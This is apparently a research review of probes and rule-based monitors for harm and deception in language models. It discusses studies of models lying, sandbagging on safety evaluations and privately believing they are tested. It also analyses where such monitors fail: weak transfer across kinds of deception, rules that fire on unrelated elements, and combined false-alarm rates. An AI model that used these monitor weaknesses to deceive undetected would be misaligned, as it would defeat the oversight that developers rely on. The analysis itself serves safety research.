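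Hate and adult content therefore seem to carry information about harm beyond the shared direction. A weak remainder, such as the one for fraud, is harder to interpret. Adding the fraud remainder to an unrelated instruction, such as a request for a recipe, does little to make that instruction look harmful, but this may be because the harm in fraud depends on context. For example, a stolen identity document matters in a tax claim but hardly at all in a recipe. The team also scaled all the remainders to a standard length for each model, so the experiment does not measure how much of each category's harm vector is shared.

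The remainders are also less independent of general harm than the formula implies. When the team added a remainder at one layer, general harm usually increased at later layers, and by more than when they added a random perpendicular direction. Later layers can combine directions that are perpendicular in earlier ones, just as InceptionV1 combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads. A model may therefore represent kinds of harm partly separately in earlier layers and then combine them in later ones.

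### Harms that depend on a policy

This taxonomy groups political campaigning and tailored financial advice with malware and child abuse, but the first two include lobbying, retirement planning and debt management, which are legal and often useful. A company may tell its model to avoid them because of legal liability or a wish to stay out of politics. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list of 15 categories in *HarmProfile*, based on safety standards and companies' usage policies. It also includes political campaigning and financial advice, along with copyright infringement.

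These entries give another reason to doubt that the main direction found by Shah and colleagues represents harm. Five of the 55 probes were for kinds of financial advice. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, the 5% of their total squared length that lies outside the main direction is less than three vectors' worth, so those five cannot all be unrelated to that direction. Unless the questions about tax and debt were dubious, a direction shared by debt management and weapons is more likely to reflect company policy or the style of the questions than harm.

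### One concept of harm or many

The three tests for a real category give different results for "harmful". Its members do have something in common in the world, since most of them could hurt or wrong someone. But companies also count some requests as harmful only because they chose to, and the members do not all call for the same response. The category looks much more like a list with some real clusters than a natural kind.

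Inside the model, the evidence for a single concept is stronger. Adding one harm direction makes unrelated harmless requests look harmful, and different kinds of harm increase the same general signal in later layers. The evidence for many concepts is the remainders for hate and adult content, and the differences Zhao and colleagues found between harm directions. Both views could be right if the network has a shared variable as well as more specific ones, like the "shared" network described at the beginning.

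A general harm vector is weak evidence by itself that harm is a single concept, because any set of vectors can be averaged. Suppose the directions for 11 kinds of harm are all perpendicular to each other. Their average still has a cosine similarity of 1/√11, or about 0.3, to each of them, and a probe that used it could separate all 11 kinds from harmless requests. If one kind is left out of the average, the similarity to that kind falls to zero.

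None of these studies of harm trained a detector on some kinds of harm and tested it on a kind deliberately left out. Shah and colleagues tested on another collection, but it may contain the same kinds of harm, and its wording also differed. A researcher could run this test with the pairs that Park and colleagues wrote, by training a probe and setting its threshold on ten categories, then testing it on the eleventh.

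### The conditions for deception

A detector for just one condition of a lie would raise many unwanted alarms. The examples below show what each condition picks out.

| What the model does | False statement | Believes it false | Means to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies using a confidential tip that it used | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives an outdated population figure by mistake | yes | no | no |
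| Writes a story whose narrator was born on Mars | yes | yes | no |
| Plays a pirate and claims to own a ship | yes | yes | no |
| Runs one test out of fifty and reports only "the test I ran passed" to suggest that the code works | no | no | yes |

A detector of false statements flags the lie, but also honest mistakes, fiction and role-play. A detector of statements the model believes to be false excludes the mistakes but still flags fiction and role-play. A detector that requires all three conditions flags only the lie. It therefore misses the misleading report about the tests, which is a problem if the monitor should also catch it.

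Psychologists would count that report as deception. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) says they define deception as an act meant to make another person believe something that the deceiver considers false. This definition is still a conjunction, but it has different parts, and both must concern the same claim. The binding problem therefore arises again. Separate scores for "wants to persuade" and "thinks something is false" would not be enough, because a model can sincerely recommend a vaccine while mentioning a myth it knows to be false.

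Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Known falsehoods are easier to elicit, and follow-up questions can help expose a model that has misled someone without lying. For example, if a user asked how many tests the model ran, it would have to either admit the truth or lie. But the researchers point out that fiction is a problem for a falsehood detector, because it is unclear whether lines in a story count as false statements.

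### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same factual statement as its answer. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Natarajan's version excludes the last five tokens of the answer, so the probe receives activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

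Goldowsky-Dill's probe was trained on simple facts but had AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complicated tests. In one, the model plays a trading agent that receives a confidential tip and could trade on it, against company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. These results are some of the best evidence for a general representation of deception.

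However, the probe also flagged fiction and role-play, and sometimes honest answers. In one of Natarajan's examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer. The team suggests that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

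Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.984 on a game where the model was instructed to lie to 0.374 on a test where a role or social pressure gave it a reason to lie. On sandbagging, the probe scored 0.518, far below Goldowsky-Dill's result, so success may depend heavily on the model or the examples.

They then wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, evasion, forgery and white lies. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the subject of the training facts explained only 2.5%. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers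 chose the probes after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

### Lies that look more honest than the truth

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, varies both what a model lies about and why. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of its datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained linear probes on simple, direct lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The table compares these probes' AUROCs with those of probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

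| What the model lies about | A fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

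The last column shows results from probes that read the deeper layer's activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. The activations clearly differ between lies and honest answers, but not always in the way the other probes learned to detect. A probe trained on the same dataset may also rely on clues unrelated to deception, such as the words "I don't know".

In the last row, the ordinary probes did much worse than guessing, usually rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The original Liars' Bench study also found an AUROC of 0.12 on this test with a different model. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way from direct lies, though they note that differences between the training and test data probably contributed to the result.

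The probes might instead be detecting something like misconduct. A model that honestly admits it knows how to do something hazardous is close to helping with it, while a model that lies by denying it sounds like it is refusing a harmful request, which is normally good behaviour. A probe that confused dishonesty with misconduct would therefore score the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, part of the trouble with "deceptive" comes from its overlap with "harmful".

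The team also trained probes separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. None of the three was the best training data for every dataset, and the best choice changed with the layer. A mixture of all three was never best. If all kinds of lie shared a strong direction, training on several kinds should have helped a probe find it. But the researchers used only 1,000 training examples and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, sparse autoencoder units did no better than ordinary activations.

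### Examples that may not be deception

Poor results across datasets suggest that deception is many concepts, but only if the examples really are deception. Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence.

A deceptive act may be a reflex. A poker player who bluffs thinks about what the other players believe, but an opossum that misleads predators by playing dead probably does not think about what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a response to the name without any goal about what Alice believes. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the other party seems to know and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

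Role-play raises another difficulty. One prompt in a test collection called MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. The Gemini models rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts. When asked to guess the writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher.

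An instruction may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it may really have accepted the new identity, in which case its answers were false but sincere. Tests in which a model misstates what it is may therefore not be examples of deception.

Mislabelled examples can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a probe perfectly detects the intention to deceive, but half of the "lies" in a test are role-play without that intention. The probe always ranks the real lies above the honest answers, but ranks the role-play above the honest answers only half the time, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random labelling errors can lower the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so they cannot explain the AUROC of 0.13 on lies about hazardous knowledge.

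### One concept of deception or many

In the world, deception is more plausibly a single category than harm is. People who deceive on purpose have to keep track of what others believe, and they tend to change their story when someone becomes suspicious. These properties aren't part of the definition of deception, and an investigator who has learned about them from fraudsters can apply that knowledge to spies. The case for a single category is much weaker if deception also includes stick insects, opossums and models with trained reflexes.

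Whether a model uses one variable for all its deception is less clear. *Rift* (2026) argues that it does. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes trained on lies told in role-play also worked on lies told in a bluffing game, even across model families. However, both settings involve instructions to say something false, so these results show that one kind of deception has a similar representation in different languages and formats. They are much weaker evidence that omissions and bluffs share that representation.

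Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Caught in the Act*, but a single concept can also produce their results. They trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. To see how one concept can produce several directions, suppose honest answers have an average activation of (0, 0) and deceptive ones (1, 1), and the second number is noisier. If the first probe relies on the first number, removing its direction leaves the second number untouched, so another probe can still detect deception. For the same reason, we can infer little about the number of harm concepts from the fact that Shah's probes still worked after the team removed their original directions.

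Steering could show more directly which representations the model uses, but *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together. Different forms of deception may also have no shared mechanism. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack because its search happens to favour those moves, although it has no variable for that attack. They expect simple forms of deception in language models to have separate mechanisms. A common feature of complex deception so far is that models usually have to write out their plans, but this will help less with detection as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning.

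Of these experiments, the one by Natarajan and colleagues comes closest to testing a monitor on an unfamiliar kind of deception. They tried each of the 16 specialised probes on artificial examples of all 16 kinds. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, which suggests a shared signal. Six of the probes also gave very similar scores to the same answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, while the counterfeiting probe's scores differed from the rest. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the probe specialised for that kind was among the three best at detecting it, compared with 3 of the 16 expected by chance. These results favour the view that deception is a few overlapping concepts rather than one or 16.

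Even a strong shared signal may not make a usable alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification in recorded sessions of Gemini agents. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 2% on neutral steps, the probe caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% setting. The probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recordings, so they could detect signs of deception in the text but not Gemini's intentions.

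These studies test probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception, but none trains a probe on all kinds but one and tests it on the remaining kind while keeping the style of the examples fixed. Natarajan and colleagues already have artificial examples of 16 kinds, so that experiment would require training only 16 more probes.

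## Monitors that combine detectors by rule

If a model represents harm or deception as several overlapping concepts, a developer can detect each concept separately and combine the results with a written rule, rather than look for one detector that covers them all. For example, a phishing monitor might raise an alarm when a detector for content creation and a detector for requests for personal data both fire. This can work even if the model has no variable for phishing.

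### GAVEL's elements and rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, borrow this idea from computer security, where defenders share written rules for recognising attacks. They describe what a language model is doing with 23 "cognitive elements". Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "provide", and three are tasks, such as "create content". Another six are behaviours, such as "threaten", and the last seven are topics, such as "taxation". Nine rules combine the elements into types of misuse, including these six:

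| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content and (click or provide or personal information) |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | write a database query and incorrect query syntax |
| Tax scam | threaten and taxation |
| Election propaganda | create content and electoral politics |
| Racism | create content and ethnoracial identity and (threaten or hate speech) |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally and (any instruction to the user or payment tools) and (build trust or pose as a human) |

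If the element detectors never made mistakes, eight of the nine rules could each be replaced by a single weighted sum. For phishing, "create content" would have a weight of 3 and the other elements 1 each, with an alarm at 4 or more. The exception is the romance rule. When the model engages emotionally, the rule should fire on "click" with "build trust" and on "payment tools" with "pose as a human". It should not fire on "click" with "payment tools" or on "build trust" with "pose as a human". Both pairs of conversations contain the same elements overall, so their total scores are equal under any weights and no threshold can separate them, as with exclusive or (XOR). A linear detector can therefore express the logic of most of GAVEL's rules, and differs from them mainly in its training data.

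For each element, the team used 300 of the short examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had the monitored model think about the element while revising each example, and recorded activations from its attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They then trained a small classifier on these activations to estimate the probability of each of the 23 elements for every five tokens.

The classifier learns one element at a time, which saves a lot of work, because 23 elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples. But each example counts as positive for its own element and negative for the other 22, even if it contains some of them. One of the team's examples of a threat, "You will regret this unless you pay me", also demands money, yet it counts as a negative example for the element "send or transfer". Many such examples could teach the classifier to miss one element when another is present,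 so a rule that requires both could fail. This doesn't seem to have caused much of a problem. In 54% of the malicious conversations that the monitor detected, several elements were active on the same token, though that alone doesn't prove that all of them were present.

### Rules against a classifier for whole categories

The main tests used Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each type of misuse had 100 test conversations, 50 more for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects. In the harmless conversations for racism, for example, users ask about the culture or history of an ethnic group. The team compared GAVEL with a classifier trained on whole types of misuse, using 1,000 conversations of each type.

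| Result | Rules over elements | Classifier for whole types |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average false positive rate | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| False positive rate on phishing | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate on elections | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Phishing and elections account for about three-quarters of the second classifier's false alarms. For SQL injection, romance scams and fake customer support, its AUROC was slightly higher than GAVEL's. Its threshold also made it flag phishing more readily. The reported accuracies imply that it caught about 99% of phishing conversations, while GAVEL caught about 94%. The threshold can't explain the whole difference in false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and on phishing it was 0.89 for the classifier and 0.99 for GAVEL.

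The classifier for whole types seems to have learned only from malicious conversations. If so, nothing in its training distinguished phishing from an ordinary email. GAVEL didn't need harmless conversations either, which is an advantage when they are scarce. But most developers would include them in training, so the comparison doesn't show that rules beat a well-trained probe for the whole category. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked out without labels usually did worse than trained classifiers, which suggests that such a probe may do better than rules.

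GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations as well as the training examples. The detectors may therefore have learned how GPT-4.1 writes a threat, and the near-zero false positive rates may not hold on other text. The rate was 8.8% on UltraChat, a collection of general-purpose chats, and 0.8% on a collection of everyday dialogues. The rates also vary within the team's own data. When the team compared two sources of activations, the version it chose had false positive rates of 14% on fake customer support and 9% on racism, but the main results report 0% for both.

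Other results suggest that the elements are more than patterns of wording. With training examples only in English, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of the misuse in Spanish and Mandarin for the four types tested, with at most 2% false alarms. A language model that read the text and knew what to look for in each category did about as well on the ordinary English tests. GAVEL's main advantage there is that it needs less computation; it slowed Mistral by less than 1%.

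### What the rules pick out

A rule can do well on its test set and still define the wrong category. The rule "Create content and electoral politics" covers fabricated stories about a candidate, but also a leaflet with a candidate's real policies and a reminder of when the polls open. That suits a company that wants no election material at all, but it's too broad for a monitor of harmful propaganda. A rule that worked as written would have flagged lawful campaign writing, so GAVEL's false positive rate of only 2% on elections suggests that the harmless conversations contained little of it.

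The phishing rule leaves out deception, so it also fits a club newsletter that asks members to update their addresses. To add "and deceptive", developers would need a reliable detector for deception. They could also exclude legitimate senders with "and not", if a detector could recognise them.

A rule that joins elements with "and" can also fire when the elements are unrelated. GAVEL counts an element as present if it appears anywhere in a window of text, usually the whole conversation. Suppose a novelist asks for a threatening line for a villain and, twenty messages later, asks when tax returns are due. The rule "threaten and taxation" can then fire, although nobody has threatened anyone about tax. This is the loss of binding described earlier, but across messages. A shorter window would prevent this error but miss scams that develop slowly, such as a romance scam that begins with weeks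 of friendly messages.

These faults are at least visible. Anyone can read the elections rule and object to it, which is much harder with several thousand weights. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' paper, for example, the plain-language version of the phishing rule has the instruction "grant" where the formal version has "provide", and a careful reader can spot the mismatch without running any code.

GAVEL comes fairly close to the test proposed earlier, in which a monitor must catch a kind of case left out of its training. Its element classifier was trained on short examples of single elements, then had to recognise whole phishing conversations. The test isn't entirely clean, because the team used some misuse conversations to set thresholds and wrote the rules with these types of misuse in mind. The AUROC of 0.99 is the better evidence, since it doesn't depend on a threshold. It shows that detectors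 for familiar parts can work in an unfamiliar combination, but only after someone has specified the combination.

### How errors combine

Rules combine detectors' mistakes as well as their successes. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when any of n detectors fires, and their false positive rates are φ₁ to φₙ. If their false alarms are independent, the monitor's false positive rate is

1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ)

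With 55 detectors, one for each kind of harm in the probing experiments on Llama, and a rate of 1% each, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁵, or about 42%, if the detectors were independent. Real detectors aren't, because an odd message can set off several at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives limits that hold whether or not detectors are independent. The combined rate is at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of the rates, which here means between 1% and 55%.

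To bring the combined false positive rate down to 1%, a developer has to reduce each detector's rate to about 0.018%, which means raising the thresholds and missing more harm. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve and are three standard deviations higher, on average, for its kind of harm than for harmless requests. It catches 75% of that harm at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 29% at 0.018%. Adding a detector may also increase false alarms without catching more harm. In that paper's tests, the best classifier alone detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and all three together also detected 48.

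Joining detectors with "and" has the opposite effect. If three detectors each catch 90% of cases and their misses are independent, all three fire on about 73% of cases (0.9³). If their misses are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Adding a condition to a rule makes it more precise but can also make it miss more cases.

The phishing rule combines both effects. Suppose that each of its four elements is wrong 5% of the time, whether it is present or absent, and that the errors are independent. A chat with no element present sets off the rule if "create content" fires by mistake and at least one of the other three does too:

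0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.007

The rate is much higher for harmless chats that contain some of the elements.

| Harmless chat | Elements really present | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the weather | None | 0.7% |
| A question about which details a bank will want | Personal information | 5% |
| A birthday invitation | Create content | 14% |
| A newsletter that asks members for their addresses | Create content, provide | 91% |

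So "and" protects strongly against false alarms only when all the parts are absent. For the many people who use language models mainly to write things, the rule depends almost entirely on the other three detectors. In the last row, the detectors are mostly right and the rule is wrong, so better detectors would make the false alarm more likely. The first figure also depends heavily on the detectors' errors being independent. If the same chats tend to confuse every detector, it could be as high as 5%.

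A rule that looks for an element "anywhere in the conversation" joins the detector's results on every segment with "or". A chat of 1,000 tokens has 200 segments of five tokens. If a detector fires by mistake on one segment in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will fire by mistake at least once in about 18% of such chats. Requiring it to fire at least twice reduces this to under 2%, but could miss a harmful conversation that contains the element only once.

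### Rules learned from data

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) find the rules automatically. They start with sparse autoencoder (SAE) units for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, and record whether each unit fires on the last token, whether it fires anywhere in the text, and whether it fires at least twice. They keep the records that best separate labelled positive examples from negative ones. They then use several methods to search for a short rule that combines these records with "and", "or", "not" and XOR. One method trains an ordinary weighted sum, rounds its weights to whole numbers, and uses chip-design software to turn it into logic.

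Across 24 tasks, the rules used 3.8 units on average and were right 80.5% of the time. Probes that used all 16,000 units of an SAE were right 81.7% of the time, and the rules matched or beat them on 10 tasks. But the rules could use every token and several layers, while these probes could use only the last token at one layer. When the rules were limited in the same way, they were 7.6 percentage points behind. Evidence from earlier tokens and other layers therefore seems to have closed most of that gap. The best probes on ordinary activations were more accurate than both.

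A learned rule reflects the labels, including any accidents in how they were collected. Spanioli and David found that their rules exposed shortcuts of this kind in some datasets, because a four-unit rule is short enough for a person to check. The check relies on the units meaning what their descriptions suggest, and feature absorption can keep a general unit from activating on a common special case. A handwritten rule expresses what the developer meant, but it may leave out something that the developer forgot and the data would have revealed.

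### Harm that exists only in the combination

Some harm doesn't belong to any single part. Two cleaning products can each be safe to use and still give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, study the equivalent for models that draw pictures from text, with a collection of tests called TwoHamsters. Let V be a set of concepts, G(V) the picture in which a model combines them, and F a judgement that equals 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The harm exists only in the combination if

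F(v) = 1 for every v in V, and F(G(V)) = 0

The collection has 51 pairs of concepts in six categories of harm and about 20,000 prompts. Each concept in a pair is acceptable alone, but a picture that combines them is hateful or suggests violence, for example.

The team tested 13 models, ten of which take only text. A picture counts as a failure if it is unsafe and contains both concepts. By this measure, a model can appear safe because it failed to draw what the user asked for, so the team also reports how often a model avoids harm when both concepts appear.

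| Model | Both concepts appear | Avoids the harmful combination | Avoids it when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of these models, looks far safer than FLUX.1 in the middle column, mostly because it leaves out a concept more often. Models lose this accidental protection as they get better at following instructions.

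Among existing filters, the one supplied with Stable Diffusion detected none of the unsafe pictures, and the best image-only filter detected 53%. A prompt filter detected 83%, and combining it with the best image-only filter raised the figure to 92%. An "or" rule would give the same result if the two filters' misses were independent, since 1 − 0.17 × 0.47 is about 0.92. But the published precision and accuracy figures imply that the prompt filter and the combination each flagged about 35% of the harmless cases. Precision was still 97%, but only because the test included very few harmless cases.

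A monitor with a detector for every concept could use a rule for each harmful pair. However, 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and someone would have to decide which are harmful. Whether a pair is harmful often depends on history or a current joke, so the answer can change. Many pairs are harmful only in a certain arrangement, so even a correct list would flag some harmless pictures.

Training on examples of harmful pairs may avoid the need for a list, provided the pairs have something in common. The team tested this with two existing filters.

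| Share of harmful pictures detected | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 21% | 25% |
| After training, on new pictures of familiar pairs | 91% | 85% |
| After training, on pairs left out of training | 68% | 70% |

The last row describes the kind of test that was missing for types of harm in language models. Training the filters on some pairs raised their detection of other pairs well above the starting point, so harmful combinations have something in common beyond being on the same list. But the filters missed about three in ten pictures of unfamiliar pairs. Some concepts appear in more than one pair, which may have made the unfamiliar pairs easier to detect.

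The researchers also looked for a separate region of harmful combinations in the activations of the image network CLIP. In a two-dimensional map, pictures of harmful combinations lay near or between pictures of the separate concepts and formed no cluster of their own, but reducing so many dimensions to two can hide structure. The team's own evaluator is a small classifier on top of a fixed CLIP-type network, and its ratings correlated well with people's (0.83). On unseen combinations from another collection, the correlation fell to 0.49. So the network's activations contain information about familiar harmful pairs, but what the evaluator learned from those pairs carries over less well to new ones.

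### Whether a complete list is enough

A defender of rules can reasonably question whether a monitor needs a real category. A customs laboratory with one detector for jadeite and another for nephrite will catch all jade, whether or not jade is a natural kind. Similarly, company policies often define "harmful" by listing what the company forbids. A monitor with a reliable detector for every item on the list will catch everything the policy covers without needing a theory of harm.

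This is right as long as the list is complete. A tool can miss harmful content that isn't on its list. In the tests by Rozenfeld and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool was almost perfect on racist and anti-LGBTQ content, which are standard subjects for such tools. On delusional conversations, election propaganda and the three kinds of scam, its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, because it flagged practically nothing. A detector for hateful language shouldn't be expected to recognise a tax scam, but a developer who relied on this tool for "harmful content" would have had no warning about these five types.

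Lists can grow quickly. GAVEL comes with a tool that takes a plain description of a forbidden behaviour and writes new elements, rules and training examples. On conversations from existing collections, its automatic rules caught 97% of political risks and, on average, 94.5% of hate speech. GAVEL also added a rule for hidden advertising in medical advice, based on "build trust" and a new health topic, which caught 73% of cases. Automation can shorten the delay between discovering a kind of misuse and detecting it, but can't remove it, because someone has to notice and describe the misuse first. The remaining delay may be acceptable for a new variety of spam, but not for a harm that does most of its damage the first time it occurs.

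Each detector added to the list with "or" either increases false alarms or requires stricter thresholds on the others.

A list of elements still depends on real categories, but the elements now have to be the real categories instead of "harmful". Rozenfeld and colleagues define "threaten" to include threats of injury, legal trouble, tax penalties and urgent escalation, so it is a disjunctive concept too. A detector trained on 300 threats has to recognise ones it has never seen, and it can do that only if threats are projectible. A developer could split the element into smaller ones, but the same question would arise for each. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that, in practice, elements that are too narrow make the rules unwieldy, while elements that are too broad bring back the false alarms.

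The argument for lists is best read as advice about where to look for real categories. "Threat" and "taxation" are probably better candidates than "harmful", since people and models have used them in many contexts and a rule can reuse them. A developer still needs a general backup for harms that nobody has listed, such as a detector based on the shared harm direction. The detector will miss some new kinds of harm and add false alarms, but the rules alone would miss nearly all new kinds.

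### Monitors that translate activations into text

Another approach, translating activations into text, doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. It works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on it, though the company's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was prioritising work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, after years of trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. One reason for the urgency is that models' written reasoning now reveals less, as OpenAI has also reported for GPT-6 Astra.

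Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders show how such a translation can work. One copy of the monitored model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two copies are trained together and rewarded when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description therefore has to contain information about the activation, as an SAE's active units do, but it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary.

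The team used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested even though it hadn't said so.

Text can also preserve the binding between concepts. GAVEL's tax rule could fire on both "the caller is threatening the taxpayer" and "the taxpayer is asking about a threatening call", but a reader can tell them apart if the translation gets the relationship right.

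Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so it guarantees neither. The two copies could in principle come to use a phrase as a code for something else, and readers find a fluent sentence harder to doubt than a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they studied. Because the translator is a full-sized language model, it needs more compute than a probe and is better suited to cases that a probe has already flagged.

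A person or another model still has to read each description and decide whether to raise an alarm. If the description is "planning to collect addresses for a mailing list", the reader needs a definition of phishing to judge whether that is phishing or an ordinary newsletter.
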